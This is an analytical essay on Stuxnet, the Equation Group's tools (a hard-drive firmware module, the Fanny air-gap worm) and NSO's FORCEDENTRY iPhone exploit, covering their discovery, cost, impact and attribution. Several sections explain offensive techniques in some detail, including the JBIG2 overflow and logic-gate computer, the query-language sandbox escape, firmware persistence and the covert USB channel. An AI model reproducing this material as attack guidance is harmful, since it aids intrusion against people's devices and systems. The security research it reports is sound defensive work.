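Stuxnet was discovered after computers in Iran kept crashing and rebooting, a fault unrelated to the centrifuges. The customer called in VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, which found the malicious files and reported them on 17 June 2010. Microsoft issued a warning about the shortcut flaw a month later, and Symantec began monitoring the traffic to Stuxnet's servers on 20 July. Iran had apparently blocked that traffic by 22 August. In September Langner's team announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Langner says people refused to believe this for months.

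The discovery also exposed the earlier operation. The 1.x versions still contained most of the valve attack code, though it was disabled, and Langner thinks researchers might never have recognised the sample from 2007 without that code.

### What it cost

Symantec estimated in 2011 that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers, managers and others. That is two and a half to five person-years of work, which would cost a few million dollars at most. Symantec based the estimate on features of the code and called the scenario around it speculation. It had not yet found Stuxnet 0.5, whose servers the attackers had registered in November 2005. McDonald and colleagues found two code bases different enough to suggest separate groups of developers. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum for one part of the work.

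The larger expense was probably in learning how the plant worked in great detail, stealing the certificates, getting the first copies into Iranian companies and testing the attacks. Langner argues that the developers must have had a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, since changes in pressure and speed have completely different effects on empty machines. This is an inference from the complexity of the code, but a persuasive one. If it is right, the attackers built or had access to a small enrichment plant.

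Press reports have put the cost at a billion dollars or more. Nobody has published a budget or breakdown to support this figure, and it is unclear whether it covers the malware, the intelligence work or a much wider campaign against Iran's programme. A test plant and years of spying could bring the total far above Symantec's minimum, but there is too little evidence to estimate how far. Langner thinks the operation needed a state's resources but still calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" compared with conventional ones.

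### How much damage it did

The main evidence of damage comes from the IAEA's inspection reports. Albright and colleagues found that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692 installed. Officials close to the IAEA told them that up to 10 per cent might fail in a normal year, but these losses came over a much shorter period. Most of the problems were in module A26, where the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 of 18 in June 2009 to ten in August and six in November, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 cascades. Across the plant, Zetter counts 984 fewer centrifuges enriching uranium in November than in June.

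Stuxnet is a plausible cause of the decline, because the June 2009 version appeared shortly before it and the motor attack matched the IR-1. Bad parts or poor assembly could also have broken the centrifuges, but Albright and colleagues thought it would be odd for Iran to build its second module worse than its first, and for the faults to take so long to appear. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", but the head of Iran's atomic agency said that Westerners had sent a virus more than a year earlier and that his staff had stopped it before it did any harm. No inspector or independent researcher has published an examination of an infected controller from Natanz.

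It is much harder to show that the losses delayed the programme. Langner estimates a setback of two years, and *Stuxnet*, an essay in Inquiries Journal, attributes an estimate of 18 months to two years to US officials, who had an interest in the operation looking successful. But Albright and colleagues found that Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was replacing centrifuges, though it remained far below what the machines should have achieved. In February 2011 the same analysts called the effect of the attack "significant" and said it had rattled the Iranians, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But they also concluded, as quoted in the Iran Times, that Stuxnet did not "even delay" the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

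Other analysts are more sceptical. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She suggests that it may even have helped Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her as arguing that the attack revealed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed, and that the number of centrifuges rose afterwards. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet produced "at best" a temporary slowdown in enrichment. Cato adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

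The stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not rule out a delay. Iran may also have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges, according to the analysis in the Iran Times, so losing 1,000 could have mattered more than the production figures show. Langner notes, however, that Iran always kept many spares. In the summer of 2010 it was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. The evidence supports a loss of about 1,000 centrifuges, probably because of Stuxnet, and some months of disruption, but it does not support a two-year delay with any confidence.

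Langner argues that the attackers kept the damage modest on purpose. In his view, destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed Iran any longer than the slow sabotage did, because Iran could have replaced them from stock. Repeated, unexplained failures would also make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. The design of both attacks fits this explanation, but so would almost any amount of damage, which makes it hard to tell whether the attacks failed.

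### Why the attackers accepted more risk

Langner argues that the attackers became less worried about discovery between the two generations. Stuxnet 0.5 hid inside what looked like an ordinary Siemens project, and only someone looking for it specifically would have understood it. The 1.x versions spread widely and carried zero-days and stolen certificates, so any antivirus researcher who saw them would have known they were important. The motor attack was also cruder. It stopped the plant's own control program for up to an hour, and infected monitoring computers contacted the controllers every five seconds in a pattern that Langner says a properly equipped laboratory could not have missed.

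Langner suggests that the attackers added more ways of spreading because they had lost their earlier way into the plant and needed code that could reach it on its own. He also speculates that by 2009 some of the people in charge may have seen benefits in exposure, because it would show the world what the United States could do. The loss of access explains the extra ways of spreading with fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require that the attackers wanted to be found. Langner himself thinks it would be a stretch to say that they did.

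Stuxnet also had a short useful life. The valve attack depended on the exact layout of the cascades, which Iran later changed, and Langner says that even a small change could have made it useless. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, Stuxnet therefore had low Persistence, which favoured using it early. The attackers also kept using it, releasing new versions in March and April 2010. The last infection that Symantec traced took place in May, a month before Stuxnet was discovered.

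### Who was responsible

Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, in an operation reportedly codenamed Olympic Games. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, reports that the operation began under President George W. Bush, who wanted an alternative to relying on diplomacy or supporting an Israeli air strike. Her account relies mainly on the work of Zetter and David Sanger, a New York Times journalist who interviewed American officials involved in the operation. She cautions that much of the record is classified and that the available sources are selective.

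Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged the operation, and the code contains few reliable clues to who wrote it. Researchers found a folder named "myrtus", which some linked to the biblical story of Esther, and a number that could be read as the date on which Iran executed a prominent Jewish businessman in 1979. Symantec warned against drawing conclusions from either, because attackers have an obvious motive to implicate someone else. The attackers' detailed knowledge of Natanz is better evidence, since it points to a state with good intelligence on Iran's nuclear programme and access to centrifuges of the same kind. Few states fit that description, but the case for naming these two governments still depends on what unnamed officials told journalists.

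## The Equation Group's tools for its most valuable victims

The Equation Group is Kaspersky's name for a group of hackers that spied on governments, companies and researchers from 2001 at the latest, and perhaps from 1996. The name refers to the group's heavy use of encryption. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) is the main public account of its tools. Kaspersky was then following more than 60 advanced hacking groups and considered this one the most sophisticated. Much of the evidence suggests that the group belonged to the NSA, though Kaspersky did not say so.

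The developers of fast16 and Stuxnet each built a tool for one kind of target, but the Equation Group had many targets and chose its tools according to each target's value. It usually started with a validator, which checked whether a victim was interesting. Those who were got a full spying platform, and a very small number also got a module that rewrote the firmware of their hard drives.

### How Kaspersky found the group

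Kaspersky's researchers found the group by accident while studying Regin, a spying tool they attributed to another state operation. The infected computer was in the Middle East, and they nicknamed it "The Magnet of Threats" because at least four other hacking groups had also infected it. One module on it did not fit any of these groups and turned out to be part of EquationDrug, one of the Equation Group's platforms. The researchers then found the other tools by looking for files that had similar code or contacted the same servers.

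Infecting a computer that other spies have already infected is risky, because an investigator looking into one infection may find the others. The NSA driver list that mentioned fast16 suggests that the agency knew this.

Kaspersky took over about two dozen of the Equation Group's roughly 300 servers, so some infected computers connected to its researchers instead. Much of what it knows about the victims comes from those connections and from its customers' computers.

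### Reaching the victim

The group could be very selective about whom it attacked. On some Islamist discussion forums, it planted a script that ignored visitors who had not logged in or who came from certain internet addresses in countries such as Jordan, Turkey and Egypt. The script sent every other visitor's username to a separate server, which could then attack or skip that person. The group also attacked people through advertisements on popular Middle Eastern websites and repeatedly targeted customers of one satellite internet provider in Afghanistan.

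Kaspersky identified seven exploits in the group's malware and says the group used at least four of them as zero-days. The hackers behind Aurora, a 2009 campaign, had used one of the seven first. Kaspersky says the Equation Group captured it and used it against government users in Afghanistan. Losing a captured exploit does an attacker little harm, and using one may lead investigators to suspect someone else. The Equation Group could try up to ten exploits on a victim, but Kaspersky never saw it try more than three. If all three failed, it did not infect the computer.

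Some attacks required work outside the computer. In 2009 a leading scientist, whom Kaspersky gives a pseudonym, flew to Houston for an international conference. After he got home, he received a CD of pictures from the event, which was a normal thing for organisers to send. When he opened the slideshow, a program on the disc used three exploits, two of them zero-days, to infect his computer, then installed the validator. Other participants received infected discs too.

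Kaspersky doesn't believe the organisers were responsible, and it doesn't know how the attackers got hold of the discs. It describes the case as interdiction, which means intercepting goods in transit and replacing them with altered ones. Goodin (2015), in *How “Omnipotent” Hackers Tied to NSA Hid for 14 Years* (Ars Technica), says someone apparently tampered with the CD in the mail. The group had similarly infected a target in 2002 or 2003 through an installation disc for Oracle's database software.

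The Houston attack required someone to know who had attended the conference, copy the look of the official disc and get access to the mail. An estimate of the software's cost would leave out this work. The attackers also put two zero-days on a disc that they could not get back once it was mailed, in order to install a validator. This suggests that they were more willing to risk zero-days than the tools that came after it.

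### From the validator to the full platform

Kaspersky calls the validator DoubleFantasy. It checked whether a victim interested the attackers and meanwhile kept a way into the computer open. If the victim did not interest them, they removed the validator. Kaspersky found samples from only four major versions, though the latest was numbered 13, and concluded that it was probably seeing a small part of the group's activity.

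Victims who passed this check received either EquationDrug or its successor, GrayFish. Antiy's *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* also describes the attackers using a simple tool first and a complex one once they had confirmed the target.

The group developed EquationDrug between 2003 and 2013. Kaspersky compares it to a small operating system, with a core that loads plugins for particular jobs. Some record keystrokes, collect saved passwords or monitor web browsing. Another runs code hidden in ordinary-looking network traffic, so the attackers can reach the computer without waiting for the implant to contact them. EquationDrug kept stolen data in encrypted files disguised as Windows fonts, and apparently deleted itself if it received no commands for several months.

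The attackers chose plugins for each victim instead of installing them all. Kaspersky attributes this partly to the risk of detection, since each extra function gives security software more to detect. It also means that a captured copy reveals only the parts used on that victim. Kaspersky found 30 distinct plugin ID numbers and estimated from gaps in the numbering that another 86 were missing. However, the numbering it describes uses only even numbers, which leaves room for 72 in the gaps. On either figure, researchers had found less than a third of the plugins.

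GrayFish, which the group built between 2008 and 2013 for newer versions of Windows, was harder to find and to study. It took control as the computer started and then launched Windows itself, step by step. It stored its code and the data it stole encrypted in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and left no malicious program files on the disk. GrayFish calculated the key for its next stage from an identifier belonging to the victim's Windows folder, so nobody could decrypt that stage without information from the infected machine. If any stage failed, GrayFish destroyed itself.

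To get into the kernel, GrayFish used a flaw in a legitimate driver from CloneCD, a program for copying discs. Windows trusted the driver because it had a valid digital signature. Researchers had discovered the flaw in 2009, but nobody had revoked the signature by the time Kaspersky wrote its report. So even the group's best platform did not depend on secret flaws at every step.

### The module that rewrote hard drives

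According to Kaspersky, a hard drive contains a chip that controls all reading and writing, corrects errors and runs its own program, called firmware. Manufacturers sometimes need to correct the firmware, so drives accept updates to it. The Equation Group used this update mechanism to install its own firmware.

The Equation Group had a plugin for EquationDrug and GrayFish that replaced the firmware of a particular hard drive, which the attackers selected by its serial number. The plugin also let them read and write data in a part of the drive that Windows cannot see.

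Someone who suspects an infection will usually erase the disk and reinstall Windows, but this affects only the part of the drive that holds the user's files and programs and leaves the firmware unchanged. When the computer next starts, it loads the code that launches the operating system from the drive. According to Kaspersky, infected firmware may supply a malicious version of that code, which can then infect the new copy of Windows. The hidden area on the drive also survives erasure. Costin Raiu, who led the research team, said that GrayFish could capture a victim's disk encryption password as the computer started and save it there.

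The infection is hard to detect as well as to remove. Most drives have a function for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so security software cannot reliably look for the infection. Vitaly Kamluk, who later helped identify fast16, told the security news site Threatpost that an investigator would have to take out the drive and give it to one of the very few specialists able to find the malicious code. Reinstalling the manufacturer's firmware does not always remove the infection. Raiu wrote in a reply to a reader of Kaspersky's announcement that updates leave some areas untouched, and that one drive had refused the update because it already had the latest version.

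Kaspersky recovered two versions of the module. The 2010 version could reprogram six categories of drive, including models from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Maxtor. The 2013 version covered 12 categories and added models from Toshiba and Hitachi and some solid-state drives. *Russian researchers expose US spying program*, a Reuters story in the Irish Times, reports that these brands made up essentially the whole market and that the NSA could therefore eavesdrop on most of the world's computers.

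That conclusion goes too far. Kaspersky responded to such reports by saying it wanted to "lower the level of drama". Each model of drive needs its own altered firmware, manufacturers release new firmware every month, and Kaspersky thought even the Equation Group couldn't keep up with all of it. Covering a category of drives also doesn't mean having firmware ready for every model in it.

Nobody outside the group has published the altered firmware. Kaspersky had the module that installs it, but Kamluk said his team did not have the firmware itself, which was the sophisticated part. *Drive Firmware Security*, a later reanalysis by an independent researcher, tested the 2010 version of the module on a Western Digital drive. The module carries out single operations on a drive, and much of the decision-making probably took place on the attackers' side. Kaspersky had interpreted one of the module's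 searches through a drive's data as part of replacing the firmware, but the module appears to use it to find an implant that is already there, so that the two can exchange data. The way the module stores its data supports the idea that the implant swapped the code that starts the computer, but this remains an inference.

### What the developers had to know

Replacing firmware requires detailed knowledge of the drive. The developers had to add malicious functions to an existing program without disrupting its other functions, using commands that each manufacturer creates for its own products and does not document publicly. Kaspersky's researchers needed months just to understand what the module was doing.

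Raiu said there was "zero chance" that anyone could have done this with public information, and he believed the developers had the manufacturers' source code, the human-readable form of the firmware. Kamluk thought they probably had internal manuals, stolen by an insider or in a separate cyberattack. *Drive Firmware Security* concludes more cautiously that the developers probably had at least some internal documents, and estimates that they had been working on the tool for several years before 2010.

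"Zero chance" may be too strong. One reader of Kaspersky's announcement objected that the NSA was not the only one able to alter hard drive firmware, and linked to a hack on a hobbyist's website. But doing this to one drive is a much smaller task than building a tool that does it remotely to many kinds of drive without breaking them.

How the developers got the information is unknown. Former intelligence operatives told Reuters that the NSA could ask a company for its source code or pose as a software developer. It could also obtain the code through a security review, which the government can require before a company sells to the Pentagon. Western Digital said it had not given its source code to government agencies. The other manufacturers would not say whether they had shared theirs.

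Because the module abused a feature of the drives rather than a programming error, a patch could not simply remove the weakness. Stuxnet's attack on the Siemens controllers had the same advantage. Kamluk called the drives' weakness a design flaw and thought the group was probably still using the module in 2015.

Kaspersky estimated that altering a drive's firmware took months of development and millions of dollars. This is an outsider's guess, published without a calculation. If it is even roughly right, supporting many drive models would have taken considerable time and money, and new models would have kept adding to both.

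### How rarely the group used it

Kaspersky called the module "extremely rare" and identified only a few victims. It concluded that the group probably kept the module for its most valuable victims or very unusual circumstances. Kamluk said the module was so valuable that the group did not want to expose it.

The true number of infected drives may be higher than this count, although nothing suggests that the technique was common. Kaspersky could find the module on a victim's computer but could not scan drives for altered firmware, so it would have missed an infected drive if the attackers had deleted the module after using it.

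The Equation Group rarely used its firmware module, even though the altered firmware was hard to detect. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a state should use a tool often if it is likely to survive each use, because the state loses little by doing so. But the attackers first had to run the module in Windows, where security software could catch it. The work needed for each drive model was another reason to limit its use. Most victims also did not require it, because an ordinary implant is enough unless the victim is likely to erase the computer.

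### Fanny, a worm for air-gapped networks

Fanny is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, which the group created in 2008. It had a narrower purpose than the other tools, to map networks that an air gap protected and to run commands inside them. It travelled on USB sticks. Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* explains how the attackers used the sticks to communicate in both directions:

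1. A user plugged in an infected stick and opened it in Windows. Fanny started through the flaw in shortcut files that Stuxnet later used.
2. If the user did not have administrator rights, Fanny obtained them with a second exploit.
3. On a computer without an internet connection, Fanny set aside about a megabyte of hidden space on the next stick. It saved the computer's name, its user, its version of Windows and a list of running programs there.
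4. When that stick reached an infected computer with internet access, Fanny sent the information to the attackers' server.
5. The attackers could put commands in the same hidden space, and Fanny would run them when the stick returned to the isolated computer.

Fanny hid the space by marking it with an entry that broke the rules of the USB stick's file system. Windows, Mac and Linux computers all treated the entry as damaged data and ignored it.

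This method was slow and depended on people carrying USB sticks back and forth. Stuxnet avoided the problem by containing all its instructions, which suited sabotage of a known plant. Fanny was useful at an earlier stage, when the attackers did not yet know what was inside the target network.

Fanny's developers also made it look less important than it was. One part behaved like common criminal malware, and Kaspersky believes they wanted security products to delete it unstudied. If so, it worked, since Kaspersky's automatic systems blocked Fanny in December 2008 but its researchers did not recognise what they had until 2014. In 2010, people investigating Stuxnet noticed an earlier program that used the same shortcut flaw, but they took it for a variant of Zlob, a large family of criminal malware, and paid it little attention. Fanny also stopped spreading after a set number of infections.

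Fanny was less polished in other ways. A component meant to hide the worm's files in Windows also hid some ordinary folders, and Kaspersky suspected that nobody had tested it properly.

### The exploits shared with Stuxnet

Both of Fanny's exploits were zero-days when the group used them in 2008, and both later appeared in Stuxnet. Stuxnet's developers added the first in June 2009 and the second, the shortcut exploit, in March 2010. The first is not among Stuxnet's four famous zero-days because Microsoft patched the flaw in 2009.

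Fanny's version of the exploit for administrator rights ran on many versions of Windows, whereas Stuxnet's was for a specific one, so the two programs did not simply share a file. They did share some unusual programming habits. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same people or working closely together. A shared exploit would not prove this by itself, but the same two exploits appeared in both worms within two years, and both were secret when Fanny first used them. That is harder to explain by coincidence, though a common supplier could still account for it.

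Kaspersky also found that the Equation Group had apparently infected some of Stuxnet's first victims. The company thought it quite possible that the group's malware had delivered Stuxnet to them. Raiu said it was also quite possible that Fanny had scouted Stuxnet's targets, but there is no direct proof of either claim.

The data on Fanny's victims do not show who its intended targets were. Over five months, more than 11,200 internet addresses contacted the server that Kaspersky had taken over. About 59 per cent were in Pakistan, 16 per cent in Indonesia and 14 per cent in Vietnam. But Kaspersky collected these figures six years after Fanny's creation, and it thought there might have been as many as 50,000 infections in 2009. The figures also leave out the isolated computers that Fanny was looking for, since those could not contact a server. Kaspersky said it did not know whether Pakistan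 was the true target.

### The victims

Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the Equation Group in over 30 countries, while Goodin reports at least 42 countries. Iran had the most infections, followed by Russia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. There were also infections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Many of the infected machines were servers, often ones that manage user accounts for a whole network.

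The victims fell into several groups:

- governments, diplomatic institutions and armed forces
- companies in telecommunications, energy, oil and gas, aerospace, transport and finance
- nuclear and nanotechnology researchers
- companies developing encryption
- the media
- Islamic activists and scholars

The real total was probably much higher than the 500 victims counted, because the malware could delete itself. Kaspersky estimated tens of thousands of infections over the group's history. It also suggested a rate of about 2,000 a month in 2008, based on what looked like serial numbers in a few samples. These rose by about 4,500 in 11 weeks, but nobody outside the group knows whether each number represented an infection. The count also depends on where Kaspersky had customers and which servers it controlled, so it is a poor guide to how the group divided its effort between countries.

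Even with these limits, the difference in scale is large. The group put a validator on thousands of computers, while Kaspersky found the group's firmware module on only a few.

### The evidence that the group was the NSA

The strongest technical evidence is a match with the ANT catalogue, a leaked NSA list of spying tools. One of them, IRATEMONK, altered hard drive firmware to replace the code that starts the computer. The Finnish security company F-Secure concluded that Kaspersky had found components related to this tool. In January 2014, a year before Kaspersky's report, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver commented that if anyone ever detected such an implant, it would be "guaranteed 'NSA WAS HERE' writ in big glowing letters". Using the technique therefore carried another risk, because by then its discovery would point to its owner.

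An NSA document from 2006 is an older sign of the agency's interest. It offered interns a project to create hidden storage by modifying a hard drive's firmware. The German magazine Der Spiegel had published the document, and a reader of Kaspersky's announcement quoted it.

The developers also left names in the code. A keylogger plugin was called GROK, a name that also appears in NSA documents that Der Spiegel published. Other names, such as STRAITACID and STEALTHFIGHTER, resemble NSA code names in style, which is much weaker evidence. In March 2015 Kaspersky reported another name, BACKSNARF_AB25, which Goodin (2015), in *New Smoking Gun Further Ties NSA to Omnipotent “Equation Group” Hackers*, described as the strongest new link to the NSA.

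Other clues are consistent with an American author but would not be convincing alone. The text in the code suggests English-speaking developers. Kaspersky found that the build times matched ordinary working days in a time zone three or four hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Several labels in the malware, dated July to October 2008, also record a time four hours behind UTC, which is summer time on the US East Coast. However, the developers seem to have falsified at least one build date. *Drive Firmware Security* points out that a driver inside the firmware module is dated August 2001, although the tools used to build it came out in February 2002.

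Two anonymous former intelligence employees also supported the link. One, who had worked at the NSA, told Reuters that Kaspersky's analysis was correct. The other confirmed that the agency had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but he did not know which operations used it. The NSA declined to comment.

Kaspersky listed the code names and the links to Stuxnet but declined to name a country. According to Goodin, its researchers would say only that the sponsor must have been a state with nearly unlimited resources. But Lawfare called the group "almost certainly the NSA", and the Reuters story treated the NSA's responsibility as established. Antiy's *Analysis of the Equation Group’s EQUATION DRUG Platform* recounts that in August 2016 the Shadow Brokers offered for sale what they said were the group's tools.

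The evidence against the NSA is stronger than the evidence tying any state to fast16, because it combines leaked documents, matching code names and confirmation from former employees. Most of the remaining doubt is about how much the agency's allies took part. Allied agencies can exchange tools and exploits, so evidence that the NSA had these tools does not show that it carried out every attack in which Kaspersky found them.

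## FORCEDENTRY: a commercial iPhone exploit sold to governments

FORCEDENTRY is a zero-click exploit that NSO Group built to install its Pegasus spyware on iPhones through iMessage. NSO's customers were using it by February 2021, and Apple patched the underlying flaw that September. Citizen Lab captured a copy and named it. Beer and Groß of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, then worked out how it operated. They called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen and thought NSO's abilities rivalled those previously associated with only a handful of states.

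That makes FORCEDENTRY a top-tier tool, judged by who could have built it. But NSO is a private company, and governments that could not have built such an exploit paid to use it, often to spy on activists and journalists.

### Why NSO needed a new exploit

NSO had zero-click exploits before FORCEDENTRY. In 2019 WhatsApp fixed a flaw in its calling feature that NSO had used against more than 1,400 phones in two weeks. In 2020 NSO's customers infected iPhones with KISMET, a zero-click iMessage exploit that nobody outside NSO has publicly reported capturing.

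KISMET apparently stopped working in September 2020, when Apple released iOS 14, which opened most incoming iMessage content inside a tightly restricted sandbox called BlastDoor. Citizen Lab's *From Pearl to Pegasus* (2021) describes a Bahraini activist who updated to iOS 14 and soon received a fake DHL notice with a Pegasus link, which suggests that NSO had temporarily gone back to sending links. By February 2021 NSO had FORCEDENTRY, an exploit that got around BlastDoor. Citizen Lab suspects that NSO developed it in response to the new defence. If so, NSO needed only about five months, though it may already have known about the flaw.

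### A PDF disguised as a GIF

An attacker needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username to send the exploit. It arrived as a file with the extension .gif, which is used for short looping animations. Apple wanted these animations to repeat endlessly, so iMessage made an altered copy of each one before showing the message. It did this outside BlastDoor, in a process with a weaker sandbox.

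The copying software identified an image's format from its contents and ignored the file extension, so a file named as a GIF could reach any of more than 20 image decoders, some old and obscure. NSO's file was really a PDF containing an image in the JBIG2 format.

JBIG2 is an image compression format from the late 1990s that office scanners used to make very small PDFs of black-and-white pages. It saves space by storing one copy of each letter and drawing that copy wherever the letter appears. A file can also include corrections, which the decoder combines with the pixels already on the page. Apple's JBIG2 decoder came from Xpdf, whose source code is public, so NSO's researchers could read the code.

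NSO exploited an integer overflow. The decoder added up the symbols that a file referred to and stored the total in a space that holds numbers up to about 4.3 billion. Beyond that limit, the total starts again from zero. NSO's file pushed the total past the limit so that it came out small. The decoder then reserved too little memory for the symbols and wrote past the end of it.

The decoder would have written more than 32 gigabytes of data and crashed, but the attackers had arranged the memory so that the first few things it overwrote made it stop writing. The overwriting also changed the recorded height of the page to an enormous number. The decoder used that height to check that drawing commands stayed on the page, so the commands could now read and change memory far outside the page.

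### How drawing commands formed a computer

The attackers could now change memory, but they still had to find the data they wanted to change, because its location varies. In an attack on a web browser, a script on the malicious page can search memory and calculate the addresses. An image decoder has no scripting language, and this one read the file only once.

NSO's solution was to calculate with the drawing commands themselves. JBIG2's corrections combine old and new pixels using simple logical operations. If a black pixel stands for 1 and a white pixel for 0, AND gives black only when both pixels are black, and XOR gives black only when they differ. Two commands, each applied to a single pixel, are enough to make a logic gate:

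1. Draw pixel A over pixel B using AND.
2. Draw a black pixel over the result using XOR, which reverses it.

| A | B | After AND | After XOR with black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The final pixel is white only if A and B were both black. This is a NAND gate, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit. Addition, for example, needs only a few gates per digit. The XOR of two binary digits gives the digit of the answer, and the AND gives the carry. Adding 1 and 1 therefore gives 0 and carries 1, which is binary 10, or 2. Repeating this for each digit, and including the carries, adds numbers of any length.

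The exploit contained more than 70,000 such commands. Together they formed a small computer, with storage for the numbers in use and circuits that added and compared 64-bit numbers. This computer searched the phone's memory and prepared the next stage of the attack while the decoder processed a single image, before the message appeared on the screen. Beer and Groß called this "pretty incredible, and at the same time, pretty terrifying".

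### Escaping the sandbox with Apple's query language

The attackers still had to escape the sandbox in which iMessage copied the image. At this point an exploit usually tries to run its own machine code, and Apple has built several defences against that. FORCEDENTRY instead ran a script in a language already on the phone.

Apple's software includes a small query language, built from objects called NSPredicate and NSExpression, for filtering lists. A programmer can use it to pick out the names that begin with "t" from a list containing "one", "two" and "three". Around 2007 Apple extended the language so that a query could also call almost any function in its software. As Beer and Groß (2022) explain in their second analysis, such a query is effectively a program. The only job of the computer inside the image decoder was to make the phone evaluate one, which then did the following:

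1. It deleted the image file that had delivered the exploit from a temporary folder.
2. It sent a second query to a process outside the sandbox that handles the phone's mobile connection. Apple allowed the two processes to communicate, and the receiving process accepted almost any kind of object.
3. It got around a safeguard that keeps a query received from elsewhere switched off until some other part of the software approves it. The attackers packed their query inside an object from an Apple component for prototyping, which approved and ran any query it contained. The receiving process had not loaded that component, so they also sent an object representing a synthetic voice, which caused it to load.
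4. The second query sent the phone's model and exact software version to a server, then downloaded, decrypted and ran the next stage.

Beer and Groß could not follow the attack further because they did not have the server's response. Knowing the phone's model and iOS version would have let NSO choose code to suit it. The escape did not depend on a specific version of iOS, and it corrupted no memory, so Apple's defences against memory corruption had no effect on it. Beer and Groß found it hard to distinguish the features from the flaws.

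Attackers kept using the query language after Apple fixed the flaw that first gave NSO a way to use it. Apple restricted the language in iOS 15.1, but Black Hat's *Apple's Predicament* (2023), the summary of a conference talk, states that attackers could completely circumvent the restrictions in iOS 16. According to Beer (2023), an attack on iPhones through malicious links, which Google and Amnesty International discovered in 2023, escaped a sandbox with a query in this language. Operation Triangulation also used the language.

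### How Citizen Lab captured it

In March 2021 Citizen Lab examined the iPhone of an anonymous Saudi activist, found that it had been infected with Pegasus, and obtained a backup of the phone. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that Citizen Lab re-examined the backup later that year and found 31 files with the extension .gif that had reached the phone immediately before the infection. Twenty-seven were copies of one small file that crashed the image software, and four were disguised PDFs with JBIG2 data. The exploit was designed to delete its own file from the temporary folder, but these files had survived among the message attachments.

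The researchers recognised the files because their formats matched two kinds of crash on another phone infected with Pegasus. They had already given Apple logs of such crashes, and Apple was investigating. They sent Apple the files on 7 September, and Apple released iOS 14.8 with a patch on 13 September. Apple then moved GIF handling inside BlastDoor in iOS 15.

Marczak and colleagues attributed the exploit to NSO with high confidence. The spyware it installed deleted its traces incompletely, in a way they had seen only with Pegasus. It also used a process name they had found on an Al Jazeera journalist's phone in 2020 but never published, so an imitator could not have copied it from their reports.

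### Whom the customers attacked

Citizen Lab did not name the government that attacked the Saudi activist. It had seen the exploit used since February 2021, and on 10 February someone infected the phone of a member of the Bahrain Center for Human Rights. Citizen Lab found that the iPhones of nine Bahraini activists, including this member, had been infected with Pegasus, though most of the infections it could date took place in 2020, before FORCEDENTRY. It attributed the hacking of four of the nine activists to Bahrain's government with high confidence, but this member was not one of the four.

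Nobody knows how many phones FORCEDENTRY infected, because it leaves no lasting trace that distinguishes it from other ways of installing Pegasus. Citizen Lab believes that NSO's customers generally used it to attack iPhones between February and November 2021. Several known infections fall in that period. Citizen Lab's *Pearl 2 Pegasus* (2022) dates one of them, on the phone of the prominent Bahraini lawyer Mohammed Al-Tajer, to 2 September 2021, days after Citizen Lab had reported on other victims in Bahrain.

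In El Salvador, Citizen Lab's *Project Torogoz* (2022) confirmed infections of 35 journalists and members of civil society between July 2020 and November 2021. Most worked for El Faro, which was reporting on the government's secret negotiations with the MS-13 gang. Thirteen phones had traces of KISMET, and Citizen Lab recovered a copy of FORCEDENTRY from an attempted attack on the journalist Carlos Martínez. The attack failed because his phone ran iOS 14.8.1, which Apple had released six weeks after patching the exploit. Citizen Lab suggests that operators cannot always tell which version of iOS a target has. The failed attack also exposed a server belonging to a Pegasus customer that operated almost exclusively in El Salvador and was very likely the country's government.

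Some targets were of more obvious interest to foreign intelligence. In December 2021 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that an unknown attacker had used NSO's spyware on the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters involving the country. Reuters said the attacks took place in the preceding months, when FORCEDENTRY was in use, but no forensic report on those phones is public.

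### What the customers bought

NSO provides Pegasus as a service as well as a program. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) describes the arrangement, drawing on internal NSO documents that became public through WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company. The customer keeps the control panel and the stolen data on its own premises, while NSO runs the servers that send the attacks and relay the data. NSO registers new accounts and web addresses for each customer and appears to pay for much of this infrastructure in cryptocurrency, so that nobody can trace an attack to the government behind it. This separation also lets investigators attribute attacks from the same account or address to the same customer.

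An operator enters a phone number. The system checks whether the number belongs to a smartphone that is switched on, whether the phone runs iOS or Android, where it is and which apps it has. It also checks the customer's licence, which limits the number of targets, the number of simultaneous infections and the countries where the customer may attack phones. NSO does not allow most customers to attack phones in the United States or Israel, but it can change this policy. A ban on US numbers also would not necessarily protect an American diplomat who uses a foreign number.

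If the checks succeed, the operator only needs to press "Install", according to a former employee of an NSO affiliate in testimony quoted by The Record. The customer does not choose the zero-click exploit. In testimony transcribed in Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025), NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, explains that "customers don't care which vector they use" as long as they get the intelligence. A vector is NSO's term for a way of infecting a phone.

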